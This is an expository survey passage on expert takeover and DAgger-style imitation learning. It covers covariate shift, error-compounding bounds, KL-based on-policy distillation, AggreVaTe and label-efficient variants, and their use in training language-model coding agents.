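# Expert takeover during a learner's own rollouts: how DAgger-style mid-episode correction works, what it costs and where it fails

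## Background: imitation, rollouts and the idea of a takeover

Expert takeover is a method for training systems that act in many steps, such as a self-driving car or a language model that repairs software. The system starts a task on its own. Partway through, a more capable expert (a person, a planning program or a stronger model) takes control, and the expert's actions become training examples. The method is a form of imitation learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from examples of good behavior and needs no score for its own attempts. Takeovers address a gap in ordinary imitation learning. An expert who does the whole task alone seldom gets into the trouble that a weaker system does, so the expert's examples rarely show how to recover from it.

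### Policies, states and rollouts

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. At each step it takes in a state, which is all the information it bases its choice on, and returns an action or a probability for each possible action. The environment (a road, a kitchen, a folder of source code) then produces a new state. A rollout, or episode, is one run of a task from start to end. The horizon, T, is the number of steps in the episode, though an agent that can declare itself finished may stop before its step budget runs out. The learner is the policy in training, and the expert is the policy whose actions it imitates. Many papers call them student and teacher.

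Imitation learning differs from ordinary prediction because the learner's actions influence its later inputs. A driver who steers badly gets a different view of the road, whereas a program that labels photographs gets the same next photograph whether or not it labeled the last one correctly. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, write d_π for the distribution of states that a policy π visits when it acts from the first step on. Two policies that act differently have different distributions even on the same task.

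For a language-model agent, a step is usually a turn. The model writes some reasoning and one or more tool calls (read this file, run these tests), and a surrounding program executes the calls and appends the result to the transcript. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) writes this as h_t = h_{t−1} + (a_t, o_t), where h_t is the history after turn t, a_t is the new action and o_t is the environment's response. The next action depends on all of that text, so the agent's state is its whole history, including its earlier reasoning and mistakes. The environment also has a state, such as the contents of the disk, and the model may have seen only part of it.

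For example, a coding agent has a bug to fix and a budget of 60 turns. At turn 8 it opens the wrong file, and it keeps reading that file through turn 19. Reading doesn't change the code, but it does change the agent's state, because the transcript now holds twelve turns about the wrong file and every later action depends on them. At turn 20 an expert takes over with that transcript as its input, finds the right file in five turns and returns control. The learner resumes at turn 25 with 36 turns left. Turn 20 is the switch step, the takeover length K is 5, and the five expert actions are recovery data, meaning expert actions recorded from a state that the learner's mistakes produced.

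The example is invented but realistic. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) print the transcript of a real rollout in which the learner spent its first 29 turns failing to locate a bug before a stronger model took over. This expert kept control for the rest of the rollout, found the bug, wrote and tested a patch, and solved the task. They also found that their agents' loops most often consisted of repeatedly reading files in chunks.

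### Why demonstrations contain almost no recoveries

Behavior cloning is the oldest form of imitation learning. The developer records an expert doing complete tasks, then uses any supervised learning algorithm to train the learner to predict the expert's action from the state. The resulting policy has a small average error on the states the expert visited, but the developer needs a small error on the states the learner will visit. The difference between these two distributions of states is called covariate shift.

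Researchers who trained neural networks to drive encountered this problem early. In *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau describes ALVINN, a network that learned to steer a van in about five minutes by watching a person drive. Because the person kept to the middle of the road, the network never saw what to do when the van was off-center. Pomerleau created the missing examples with software that shifted and rotated each camera image to make 14 more, as if the van stood up to 1.25 meters to one side or pointed up to 6 degrees off course. For each new image, the software computed the steering that would bring the van back to where the driver had been heading. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016) reports the same problem and a similar remedy. The problem still occurs in a comparison in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026),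 where a behavior-cloned driver that starts near the edge of the road steers too little and drifts off it.

Shifted images work because we can use geometry to compute both the view from the wrong position and the steering that corrects it. No comparable formula produces the transcript of a coding agent that has spent twelve turns in the wrong file, so someone has to run the learner to see what it does.

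Collecting more demonstrations does not solve this problem because, as *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* points out, the expert produced every context in them. Experts do make and correct mistakes, so a large collection will include some recoveries, but these start from the expert's mistakes, which are presumably rarer than the learner's and may not resemble them. The mismatch can also arise without a mistake. Lauffer notes in *Training Robust Multi-Turn LM Agents with On-Policy Expert Corrections* that an agent that merely approaches a problem differently soon has a history the expert would not have written.

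### Four kinds of help

The developer of the coding agent could pay an expert for full demonstrations, labels or takeovers. In full demonstrations, the expert fixes bugs from turn 1 and goes more or less straight to the right file, so the learner gets examples of good work in states it may never reach. With labels, the learner stays in control. At each of turns 8 to 19, the expert writes down what it would have done, perhaps a search for the name of the failing function, while the environment executes the learner's own choice to read on. Those labels cover the right states, but each shows only the first step out of trouble, because the expert never gets a search result to act on. In a takeover, the environment executes the expert's action, so the data also show what to do with the search result and then with the file it finds. *UOPD* (2026), which applies takeovers to language-model agents,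 therefore uses each correction both as an action to execute and as a target to imitate. The developer could also train on reward alone, without an expert. If the agent uses up its 60 turns and the unit tests fail, it gets a single number that applies equally to the mistake at turn 8 and to whatever happened at turn 50. If no attempt ever reaches the right file, training has no success to reinforce. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* compares learning from reward to playing chess without a coach, and learning from demonstrations to watching a grandmaster, whose moves come from positions that a novice rarely reaches.

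Many papers call expert takeovers DAgger, although the original DAgger algorithm (Ross and colleagues, 2011) collects labels, attaching one expert action to every state visited. *RePO-VLA* (2026), a paper on robot manipulation, distinguishes the two by calling its comparison method "DAgger-style", because the expert supplies a corrective stretch after a bad state.

### KL divergence and on-policy distillation

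Papers on language models often state what the learner should minimize as a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For distributions P and Q over the possible next tokens c (a token is a word or a piece of one), the definition is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ_c P(c) · log( P(c) / Q(c) ).

It is zero when P and Q agree, and it generally changes when they trade places, which is why the direction matters.

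Forward KL uses the expert's distribution as P, so it averages over what the expert would write and heavily penalizes the learner for giving little probability to anything the expert favors. Supervised training on text the expert wrote, whether full demonstrations or takeovers, minimizes forward KL.

Reverse KL uses the learner's distribution as P, so it averages over what the learner would write and penalizes it for text to which the expert assigns low probability. A learner too small to copy the expert fully then tends to reproduce some of the expert's behaviors and drop the others, which Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023) call mode-seeking in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*.

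A small example shows the asymmetry between forward and reverse KL. Suppose each whole action counts as one choice, and at turn 20 the expert is equally likely to search for the function name or rerun the failing test. If the learner searches 99% of the time and reruns the test otherwise, its forward KL is about 1.61 and its reverse KL about 0.64, using natural logarithms. Forward KL heavily penalizes the learner for neglecting the test, while reverse KL is lower because the learner mostly does something the expert would also do.

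On-policy distillation uses these quantities to train on the learner's own text. The learner produces a rollout, and the expert model computes the probability of each token in it. Training then raises the probability of tokens that the expert considers more likely than the learner does, and lowers the rest. Agarwal and colleagues arrived at the method by treating distillation, the training of a small model on a larger one's outputs, as imitation learning with an expert that can be queried, and they allow either direction of KL. Thinking Machines uses reverse KL, which takes a single pass of the expert over text the learner has already written. The signal is as dense as a demonstration's and covers states the learner visits, but the expert never acts. In the coding example, training would make the learner less likely to open another chunk of the wrong file at turn 14, but the right file would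 stay unopened. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) explains that when training scores only the token the learner chose, lowering that token's probability does little to raise that of a better one the learner hardly ever produces. The expert also grades each token relative to the history so far. In an example from Thinking Machines, a learner treats a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic, and the expert penalizes the phrases that lead the solution astray but not the wrong final answer, which follows predictably from them. The method also needs the expert's token probabilities, which Lauffer notes most commercial interfaces do not expose, while a takeover needs only the expert's text.

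In *Decoupling KL and Trajectories*, Zhao, Xin and colleagues (2026) observe that the direction of KL and who wrote the preceding text are separate choices, and that their combinations give four familiar kinds of training.

| Who wrote the text so far | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | Behavior cloning | A relative of reinforcement learning from fixed data |
| Learner | DAgger-style supervised training | On-policy distillation |

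A takeover with supervised training starts in the lower left cell and moves toward the upper left as the expert's turns fill the history. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* quantifies this shift. If the training set keeps m expert turns per takeover, 1/m of its states come purely from the learner, or one in five in the running example.

### From DAgger to language-model agents

In DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), the expert labels the states that the learner visits but does not take control, and the learner retrains on all the data collected so far. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, argued that a human driver whose steering does not move the car gets no feedback and gives poorer labels. They let the human take the wheel, steer back to safety and return control, and recorded only those stretches. Other roboticists let the robot ask for help, and a recent survey, *Physical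 AI* (2026), lists expert queries, robot-gated requests and human-gated takeover as the routes to interactive imitation. At the end of 2025, Lauffer and colleagues adapted takeover to software agents, replacing the human with a stronger model, and variants followed in 2026. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* stops the expert after a few turns. *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents* (2026) gives the expert whole turns inside the learner's rollouts and reduces the expert's share to zero by the end of training. *Stochastic Teacher Intervention for Agentic On-Policy Distillation* (2026) points out that combining takeovers with on-policy distillation creates a mismatch, because the expert writes the tokens during a takeover while the training formula assumes that the learner wrote them.

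## How errors compound, and what DAgger guarantees

Covariate shift does more damage in longer tasks, because an early mistake leaves more steps in which to go wrong. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved an upper bound on the damage from behavior cloning that grows with the square of the task's length. DAgger, published a year later, has a bound that grows linearly, provided that the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes with little further damage.

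### The price of an early mistake

The analysis gives every step a cost between 0 and 1. J(π) is the average total cost of a T-step episode under the policy π, and π* is the expert's policy. Suppose a behavior-cloned learner disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of the states that the expert visits. Then

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε.

The argument is short if the expert always takes the same action in the same state. Until its first mistake, the learner acts as the expert would have, so it visits the same states and incurs the same costs. The chance that it makes a first mistake during the episode is at most Tε. After that, it may be in states that no demonstration covers, where a low ε doesn't limit its errors. The proof therefore uses the maximum cost of 1 for every remaining step, which adds up to at most T. Multiplying T by the Tε chance of a mistake gives T²ε.

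One mistake can lead to the next. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes a car that learns from recordings of a human driver. In the recordings, if the driver is braking at one moment, they are nearly always braking at the next. The learner therefore comes to rely on its own previous action, so once it brakes by mistake, it keeps braking.

A learner that makes a mistake with probability 1% at each step and never gets back on course has a 1 − 0.99^t chance of being off course by step t. Adding this up over the episode gives the expected number of off-course steps, which is 10.9 for T = 50 and 37.2 for T = 100, so doubling the length more than triples the number. With a mistake rate of 0.1%, the figures are about 1.25 and 4.9, which is close to the fourfold increase implied by the T² in the formula. Growth is slower at the higher rate because many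 episodes have already gone wrong early, and the number of off-course steps can't exceed the episode's length.

Now suppose that each mistake loses two steps, the wrong one and one more to get back. The learner makes an average of 0.5 mistakes in 50 steps and 1 in 100 steps, so it loses an average of 1 step in the shorter run and 2 in the longer one. Doubling the length only doubles the number of lost steps.

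| Extra cost with a 1% mistake rate | T = 50 | T = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Limit for behavior cloning, T²ε | 25 | 100 |
| The learner never recovers | 10.9 | 37.2 |
| A second mistake cancels the first | 9.4 | 28.7 |
| Every mistake costs 2 to repair | 1 | 2 |

The third row comes from a 2006 example by Matti Kääriäinen, which Ross and colleagues use to show that the limit is tight, meaning that on some problems the extra cost really does grow in proportion to T²ε. The learner predicts a sequence one output at a time, each from the output before. During training the previous output is always correct, while at test time it is the learner's own guess. The expected number of mistakes is

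T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)) / (4ε) + 1/2,

which is what one gets if each output is a yes or a no and a second mistake flips the sequence back. Even with this accidental form of recovery, the total grows as T²ε when ε is small. Ross and Bagnell built a harsher example, in which the learner's cost is (1 − εT)J(π*) + T²ε. If the expert's own cost is zero, the extra cost equals the limit exactly.

The examples that show the bound is tight prove only that a low error rate on the expert's states can go with a quadratic loss. Later theorists dispute how often behavior cloning incurs that loss. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, point out that the 2010 example concerns one particular learner that errs at rate ε. Actual behavior cloning would solve that problem perfectly after a single demonstration.

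The learner that never recovers shows how large the effect of covariate shift can be. It makes mistakes in 1% of the states on the expert's path. In its own rollouts, if every off-course step counts as a mistake, it is wrong in 22% of the states it visits over 50 steps and 37% over 100.

### Replacing the learner with the expert, one step at a time

Ross and colleagues therefore start from the error rate on the learner's own states. From here on, ε is the fraction of those states in which the learner disagrees with the expert. Their second ingredient is the recovery cost u, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert acts from then on. To state it exactly, let Q*(s, a) be the cost from state s to the end of the episode when the next action is a and the expert chooses every later one. Then u is a number for which

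Q*(s, a) − Q*(s, π*(s)) ≤ u

for every action a and every state s that the learner can reach. The result is

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε.

The proof compares episodes in which the learner and the expert share the work. In a three-step task, write L for a step by the learner and E for a step by the expert, so that LLE is an episode in which the expert takes over for the last step. The gap between learner and expert splits into three parts:

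J(LLL) − J(EEE) = [J(LLL) − J(LLE)] + [J(LLE) − J(LEE)] + [J(LEE) − J(EEE)].

The two episodes in each bracket differ only in who acts at one step. In J(LLE) − J(LEE), the learner takes step 1 and the expert takes step 3 in both, so both reach step 2 in a state the learner produced. The bracket is zero if the learner then chooses the expert's action, and at most u, by the definition of u, if it chooses another. So on average the bracket is at most u times the chance that the learner disagrees with the expert at step 2 in its own states. The T brackets, one per step, add up to at most uTε.

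In each mixed episode in this proof, the learner starts and the expert takes over at some step and finishes. Each bracket is how much worse the result gets when the takeover happens one step later. Suppose the expert takes over from the coding agent that reads the wrong file from turn 8 to turn 19. An expert who takes over at turn 16 instead of turn 15 has one more useless chunk in its transcript and one fewer turn in the budget, but otherwise faces the same job. The delay wastes about one turn, so u is small here even though the agent is badly lost.

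The size of u depends on the task. If the only cost is disagreement with the expert, u is at most 1, because the expert never disagrees with itself. If each step by the expert halves the remaining effect of a mistake, the costs add up to 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, so u is about 2. If even the expert can't recover, u can be as large as T, in which case uTε is T²ε again.

Spencer and colleagues compare these cases in toy problems with one good state, where each step adds no loss, and other states, where each step adds a loss of 1. The expert takes one action in the good state and a different action in all the others. If that second action returns the learner to the good state in one step, behavior cloning's loss can still be on the order of T²ε, because demonstrations that stay in the good state never include that action. If returning takes k steps, DAgger's loss is of order kTε. If returning is impossible,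 the loss can be T²ε for every method.

### DAgger, line by line

Under the new bound, the goal is a low error rate on the learner's own states, but those states change whenever the learner does. Ross and Bagnell had proposed two ways to handle this in 2010. Forward training uses a separate policy for each step. The policy for step t trains on the states that the policies for steps 1 to t − 1 produce, so its training states match the ones it will meet. A 60-turn task then needs 60 policies, and the developer can't stop before training the last one. SMILe starts with the expert in full control and in each round shifts a little probability from the expert to a newly trained policy. Its guarantee needs on the order of T² log T rounds, and the finished system still picks at random among old policies, some of which are bad.

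DAgger keeps a single policy and a growing dataset. In the listing below, π_i is the learner's policy in round i.

1. Start with an empty dataset D and any policy π_1.
2. In round i, form the mixture policy μ_i = β_i π* + (1 − β_i) π_i. At each step the environment executes the expert's action with probability β_i and the learner's otherwise.
3. Run μ_i for one or more episodes of T steps.
4. Ask the expert for its action in every state these episodes visited, whoever acted there.
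5. Add the pairs of state and expert action to D.
6. Train the next policy, π_{i+1}, on all of D.
7. After N rounds, return the policy that does best in validation.

Developers usually set β_1 = 1, which makes the first round ordinary behavior cloning and removes the need for a starting policy. After that, the expert's share may shrink by a constant factor each round, β_i = p^(i−1), or drop straight to zero. The theory only requires that the average of β over all rounds tend to zero.

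The expert's control in line 2 differs from the takeovers in the coding example because DAgger chooses who acts at random, independently for each turn. With β = 0.2 and 60 turns, the expert acts on 12 turns on average, but each run of expert turns lasts only 1.25 turns on average, so a five-turn search for the right file would be rare. The mixture was meant for early training, when a poor policy may reach states that a better one never will.

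### Why retraining on everything works

To show that the loop converges on a good policy, Ross and colleagues treat it as a problem in online learning, where data arrive in rounds and may change in any way from one round to the next. In round i the algorithm commits to a policy π_i and only then receives a loss function ℓ_i. For DAgger, ℓ_i(π) is the average disagreement between π and the expert in the states of round i. The average regret after N rounds compares the algorithm's choices with the best single policy in hindsight:

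(1/N) Σ_i ℓ_i(π_i) − min_π (1/N) Σ_i ℓ_i(π).

A no-regret algorithm keeps this quantity below some γ_N that shrinks to zero as N grows, no matter how the losses vary. One such algorithm is Follow-the-Leader, which in each round picks the policy with the lowest total loss so far. Line 6 of DAgger does this by training on all of D, which is why DAgger keeps the old data.

Follow-the-Leader needs strongly convex losses, which curve upward at least as steeply as some parabola and so have a single minimum. For these losses, *The Interplay Between Stability and Regret in Online Learning* (2012) proves that the total regret after N rounds is at most (2L²/α)(1 + ln N), where α measures the curvature and L limits the slope. The average regret therefore shrinks like (1 + ln N)/N, which is 0.33 after 10 rounds and 0.056 after 100. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) gives a rate of only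 1/√N for convex losses that are smooth but lack this curvature.

The rest follows quickly if the learner acts alone, so that β is zero. In that case ℓ_i(π_i) is the error rate of π_i in the states that π_i itself visits, the very ε that appears in uTε. Let ε_N be the error of the best single policy on the data from all rounds together. The average of the N error rates is at most ε_N + γ_N, and at least one of the N policies must do as well as the average. For that policy,

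J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uT(ε_N + γ_N).

The regret adds uTγ_N to the cost. To keep this term below a constant, γ_N must fall to about 1/(uT), which takes about uT rounds, ignoring logarithms. If the cost is disagreement with the expert, about T rounds are enough. That leaves uTε_N plus a constant.

The guarantee covers some policy in the sequence, not necessarily the last, so line 7 uses validation to choose one. The guarantee also does not bound ε_N. A learner too limited to imitate the expert across all the collected states keeps a high ε_N however many rounds it trains. The count of T rounds assumes unlimited episodes per round. With only a few, the proven number of rounds is of order u²T², although Ross and colleagues expect a finer analysis to bring it close to linear in T. For a modern neural network, whose loss is not convex in its weights, the no-regret property is an assumption.

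### How much the expert's control distorts the data

If β is above zero, the states in round i come from the mixture and only partly reflect what the learner would do by itself. A lemma limits the difference. Let d_μ and d_π be the distributions of states under the mixture and under the learner alone. Then, with the absolute differences summed over all states,

‖d_μ − d_π‖ ≤ 2Tβ.

With probability (1 − β)^T, the coin flips never select the expert during an episode, and the learner acts exactly as it would have alone. In all other episodes the states might be completely different, but the distance between two distributions is at most 2. The distance here is therefore at most 2(1 − (1 − β)^T), which is never more than 2Tβ. With β = 1% and T = 50, about 60% of episodes contain no expert action, and the distance is at most 0.79.

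The lemma's bound is informative only when β is below 1/T, because no distance exceeds 2. In a 60-turn task, that means less than one expert turn per episode on average. If β starts at 1 and halves every round, it first falls below 1/60 in round 7. For any schedule that shrinks β by a constant factor each round, the average penalty over N rounds falls about as fast as the average regret, so early expert control does not invalidate the guarantee.

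The lemma is too pessimistic for takeovers. It counts a whole episode as distorted if the expert acts anywhere in it, but the learner reaches every state up to the first expert action on its own. If the expert first acts at turn 20, the states at turns 1 to 20 are undistorted.

### The experiments of 2011

Ross and colleagues tried DAgger on two video games, using linear models that are tiny by current standards. In the racing game Super Tux Kart, a person supplied the correct steering, and the learner predicted the joystick position from a 25-by-19-pixel image. The track floats in space, so a kart that leaves it falls. Each round added one lap of data, about 1,000 labeled images.

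Behavior cloning did not improve with more laps, because a good driver's laps are nearly all alike. After 20 rounds, SMILe's policy still fell about twice per lap. After 5 rounds, DAgger's policy almost never fell, and after 15 it never fell. The person had full control only in the first round and labeled the learner's driving from then on.

In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state that could simulate the result of every button press. The score was the average distance Mario covered in randomly generated stages 4,200 to 4,300 units long. Behavior cloning stalled here too, because Mario often got stuck against obstacles. The planner always jumped from some distance away, so its demonstrations contained no jumps from right beside an obstacle. The interactive methods all learned to get free because the learner's own play put Mario in that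 position, and the planner then labeled it with the correct buttons.

An early measurement of what expert control adds to expert labels also came from this game. DAgger reached a distance of 2,980 when the expert acted only in round one, and 3,030 when the expert's share of the actions halved every round. When that share shrank by only 10% per round, DAgger learned much more slowly and was still improving after 20 rounds, when the expert still chose about 13% of the actions.

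A gain of 50 units is under 2%, and Ross and colleagues call it slight. They tentatively attribute it to more varied data. When an early, poor learner plays alone, Mario can stay stuck at an obstacle, and the dataset fills with near-copies of one situation. The labels are correct, but no one carries out the labeled actions. If the expert sometimes takes control, the data still include the obstacle, but Mario also gets past it to places the learner has not seen. Takeovers for coding agents rest on the same reasoning, with the agent stuck on a wrong file instead of an obstacle.

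A third test suggests that interaction with the expert helps less when the learner's actions barely affect its later inputs. The learner read handwritten words letter by letter, and only its guess at the previous letter carried over to the next step. It identified 83.6% of letters correctly when trained with the correct previous letter as input, and 85.5% when trained with DAgger.

### AggreVaTe: letting the expert finish and counting the cost

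DAgger treats all disagreements with the expert alike, although some do far more harm than others. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, illustrate the problem with a car near a cliff. A learner that drives straight over the edge may score well, because from then on the expert always chooses to go straight, which is easy to imitate.

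Their algorithm, AggreVaTe (Aggregate Values to Imitate), collects data using the mixed episodes from the earlier proof. In each episode it picks a step t at random. The learner acts up to step t − 1, the algorithm tries an action a in the state s at step t, and the expert then finishes the episode. The total cost from step t on estimates Q*(s, a), the quantity that defines the recovery cost. AggreVaTe adds the state, step, action and cost to its dataset and trains the learner to choose actions with a low expected cost. Actions that the expert can easily correct get a lower cost than those that make a crash unavoidable even for the expert.

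After many rounds, the learner's cost is at most J(π*) + Tε_class, where ε_class is the average extra cost per decision of the best policy the learner can represent, compared with the best available action. The factor u no longer appears because the data already include how much each mistake adds to the cost.

AggreVaTe needs many more episodes to get this information, because each one yields a single training example, while DAgger gets a label for every one of its T steps. AggreVaTe must also try out different actions, and if it picks them at random and learns costs by regression, the guarantee worsens with the square root of the number of possible actions. That is a factor of 4 in Mario, which has 16 combinations of four buttons, but a language model could write an astronomically large number of different turns. Ross and Bagnell suggest training with DAgger first and using AggreVaTe to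 refine the result. For coding agents, the AggreVaTe-style variant in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the shape of the rollout but trains the learner to imitate the expert's actions instead of estimating costs.

An expert far better than the learner can also mislead AggreVaTe. Suppose two roads lead to the goal, a short one between cliffs and a longer, safe one. The expert drives the short road quickly and without trouble, so the estimates favor that road at the fork. AggreVaTe may then send the learner down the short road even if no policy the learner can represent can stay on it, and the learner eventually falls.

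### What the guarantee assumes

DAgger needs an expert who can respond in every state the learner reaches. Twenty rounds of Super Mario took 100,000 labels. A planning program can supply that many easily, but Spencer and colleagues consider it impractical in many settings to keep asking people for labels. The labels must also be good, although interaction may help most when they are imperfect. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) proves that with a noisy expert, the loss from fixed demonstrations can grow exponentially with the horizon, and that online imitation avoids this.

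The guarantee also takes many rounds. Each round requires new episodes from the current learner and another training run, which takes far more compute for a language model than it did for linear models. For a 60-turn episode, even the favorable count of about T rounds means about 60 cycles of rollout, labeling and retraining, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

The advantage over behavior cloning depends mainly on a low recovery cost. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that without further assumptions, no algorithm can avoid quadratic dependence on the horizon in the worst case, even if it can query the expert throughout. Whether u is low depends on the expert as well as the task, since u measures the cost this particular expert would incur from the learner's states. A model that repairs software well from a clean start may do worse with a transcript full of the learner's mistakes, which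 makes u higher than the task alone would suggest. Some mistakes are also irreversible. If the learner deletes the only copy of a file at turn 8, an expert who takes over at turn 9 can't restore it.

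## When interaction beats more demonstrations

The T²ε and uTε bounds take the error rate ε as given, but a developer with a limited budget needs to know how low ε can get. Since 2024, theorists have reached different answers depending on whether they count the expert's time in whole episodes or single labels.

### Paying by the episode

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) counts the number n of episodes in which the expert acts or labels every step. The paper shows that behavior cloning can avoid the quadratic penalty if it trains with the log loss. Language models already train with this loss, which is log(1/p) when the learner gives probability p to the expert's action.

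Let R be the range of an episode's total cost. It is T if every step can cost up to 1, and 1 if only a final pass or fail counts. Suppose the expert always takes the same action in the same state, and the learner chooses among B candidate policies that include the expert's. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + 8R · ln(2B/δ) / n.

The proof uses the chance that learner and expert disagree at least once in an episode. As in the T²ε proof, they visit the same states until their first disagreement, so this chance is the same whichever of them is acting. Demonstrations therefore measure it without covariate shift, and a disagreement can reduce the reward by at most R.

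For example, a learner might have 500 demonstrations and 1,000 candidate policies, each with one fixed action per state. A candidate that departs from the expert in a fraction q of episodes matches all 500 demonstrations with probability (1 − q)^500. So, with 95% confidence, every candidate that matches all the demonstrations departs from the expert in at most ln(1,000/0.05)/500, or about 2%, of episodes. This bound is the same whether episodes last 50 steps or 5,000.

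The T²ε bound is still correct. If the learner makes one error in each of those bad episodes, ε is 0.02/T and T²ε is 0.02T. If it errs at every step of those episodes, ε is 0.02 and T²ε is 0.02T², but the loss in an episode can't exceed T, so the actual loss is at most 0.02T. The older analysis combined the highest error rate with the most damaging errors, and under these assumptions the two don't occur together.

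The result depends on B not growing with T, which is reasonable when one network acts at every step. With a separate policy for each step, ln B grows in proportion to T and the penalty is quadratic again. Rajaraman and colleagues proved their worst case for demonstrations in this setting, and DAgger does help here because its bound has u in place of R.

The loss may also shrink only like 1/√n if the expert picks its actions at random, as a language model usually does. If there is a penalty at every step, the learner may then need on the order of T² episodes, though the requirement is linear in T again if no single action changes the expected total penalty by more than a constant. Interaction can avoid the exponential loss that a noisy expert may cause, but Di, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* that the proof assumes the learner knows how the noise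 corrupts the expert's actions.

Foster and colleagues also prove a lower bound for every method, interactive or not. In some problems with only two states, two actions and two candidate policies, the loss is at least proportional to T/n, even though u is 1. For example, suppose 1% of a coding agent's tasks use a rare programming language with two naming conventions, and the expert always follows the same one. Each turn in the wrong convention adds 1 to the loss and has no effect on later turns. In 100 episodes, there is a 37% chance that no such task comes up, whether the expert or the learner is acting, and then the learner can only guess which convention to use.

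The lower bound covers takeovers of any length because Foster and colleagues make the expert's action available before the method selects what to execute in training, so it can execute the expert's choice for any number of steps. Interaction can still outperform demonstrations on particular problems, but it has no general advantage per episode.

In experiments by Foster and colleagues, the loss did not grow as T rose from 50 to 500 in Walker2d, a simulated walking task, and it shrank slightly in the Atari game Beamrider. It grew when small language models had to close sequences of brackets, and the researchers attribute this to longer sequences requiring a more complex expert. The learner always had the expert's architecture, so it could in principle copy the expert exactly, which a small model learning from a much larger one may not be able to do.

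### Paying by the label

Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count labeled states instead. A demonstrated step costs 1, and a label for a state from the learner's own rollout costs C, which is at least 1. Their algorithm Stagger, short for state-wise DAgger, repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy for an episode.
2. Pick one state from that episode at random and ask the expert for its action there.
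3. Update the policy with this one label.

After N labels, Stagger returns a random choice among the policies it trained along the way. With probability at least 1 − δ, the extra cost is at most

uT · (ln B + 2 ln(1/δ)) / N.

The same money buys CN/T demonstrations, for which the bound on behavior cloning is about RT · ln B/(CN). Stagger therefore has the better guarantee when C is well below R/u. If every turn of a 60-turn task counts and a mistake loses two turns, this R/u threshold is 30. If only the final test result counts, R is 1 and u is the largest drop in the expert's chance of success after one wrong action. If that drop is 5 percentage points, the threshold is 20. If one action can ruin a task that the expert would otherwise complete, the threshold is 1 and the proven advantage disappears.

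The rare programming language example shows how this fits with the lower bound. If all labels have the same price, a budget of 6,000 covers 100 demonstrations of 60 turns, and there is a 37% chance that none of them uses the rare language. Stagger spreads the same labels over 6,000 episodes, about 60 of which use it. Five-turn takeovers spread them over 1,200 episodes, about 12 of which use it, and the chance of missing the language is only about 6 in a million. In this example, the benefit comes entirely from sampling more episodes, not from recovering from mistakes, and short takeovers keep nearly all of it.

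Li and Zhang also don't count the cost of running the environment. Stagger needs 6,000 rollouts and 6,000 updates here, which would add to the cost of training a language-model agent. Their theorem assumes discrete actions and a consistent expert whose policy the learner can represent, and it covers only single labels. They suggest that a short corrective stretch may take less expert effort than labeling the same states separately, but they leave the question of how to measure that effort to future work.

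The experiments used four simulated robots from the MuJoCo benchmark, in episodes of 1,000 steps. With C = 1, Stagger matched or beat behavior cloning on several of them with half as many labels. The gains were smaller for the easier robots, Ant and Hopper. All four robots have continuous actions, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them.

### Demonstrations first, then labels

Li and Zhang also combine the two kinds of data in Warm-Stagger, which discards every candidate policy that contradicts a demonstration, then runs Stagger on the rest. Its guarantee is about as good as the better of the two methods' guarantees, except that the part based on demonstrations can be up to T times weaker than behavior cloning's bound. They conjecture that a better proof would remove this gap.

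They also construct a problem in which the combination does far better than either method alone. A walker moves along a cliff edge, where each position has its own correct action and any other action is fatal. Now and then the correct action leads to a safe slope with many more positions. A wrong action on the slope puts the walker in a rest area, where it stays until the episode ends unless it knows the way out.

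The expert never enters the rest area, so a behavior-cloned walker has to learn nearly the whole slope to avoid getting stuck there. Stagger has a cold-start problem because its first policies are untrained and soon fall off the cliff, so they seldom reach the states where a label would help. Warm-Stagger learns the cliff edge from demonstrations, then enters the rest area by mistake and needs one label to get out. With S states, its total cost is on the order of S + C. Behavior cloning is still far from the expert at a cost on the order of TS, as is Stagger at a cost on the order of CTS.

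In a simulation with 200 positions on the edge and 1,000 on the slope, Warm-Stagger clearly outperformed the other two methods when given 800 demonstrated steps. With only 200 demonstrated steps, it still had to learn the edge first. Behavior cloning did poorly even after its demonstrations had covered 80% of the slope.

One label is enough because a single action leads out of the rest area. If the way out took five different actions, a walker that received one label per episode would need at least five episodes to learn them, while a five-step takeover could show all five in one episode. Li and Zhang's analysis doesn't include this possible advantage of takeovers.

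On the MuJoCo robots, Warm-Stagger used an eighth, a quarter or half of its label budget for demonstrations. With C = 2, a suitable split between demonstrations and interaction did better than either alone on all four robots.

### When the learner can't copy the expert

Foster and colleagues and Li and Zhang mainly study learners that can represent the expert's policy. Spencer and colleagues ask what happens when this fails. They assume unlimited demonstrations, so data cost nothing and any remaining error ε comes from the learner's limits. They distinguish three regimes:

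- In the easy regime, the learner can represent the expert, and behavior cloning recovers the expert's policy.
- In the "Goldilocks" regime, it can't, but the demonstrations include every state the learner visits, at least 1/M as often as the learner visits it. Behavior cloning then loses at most the smaller of TMuε and T²ε.
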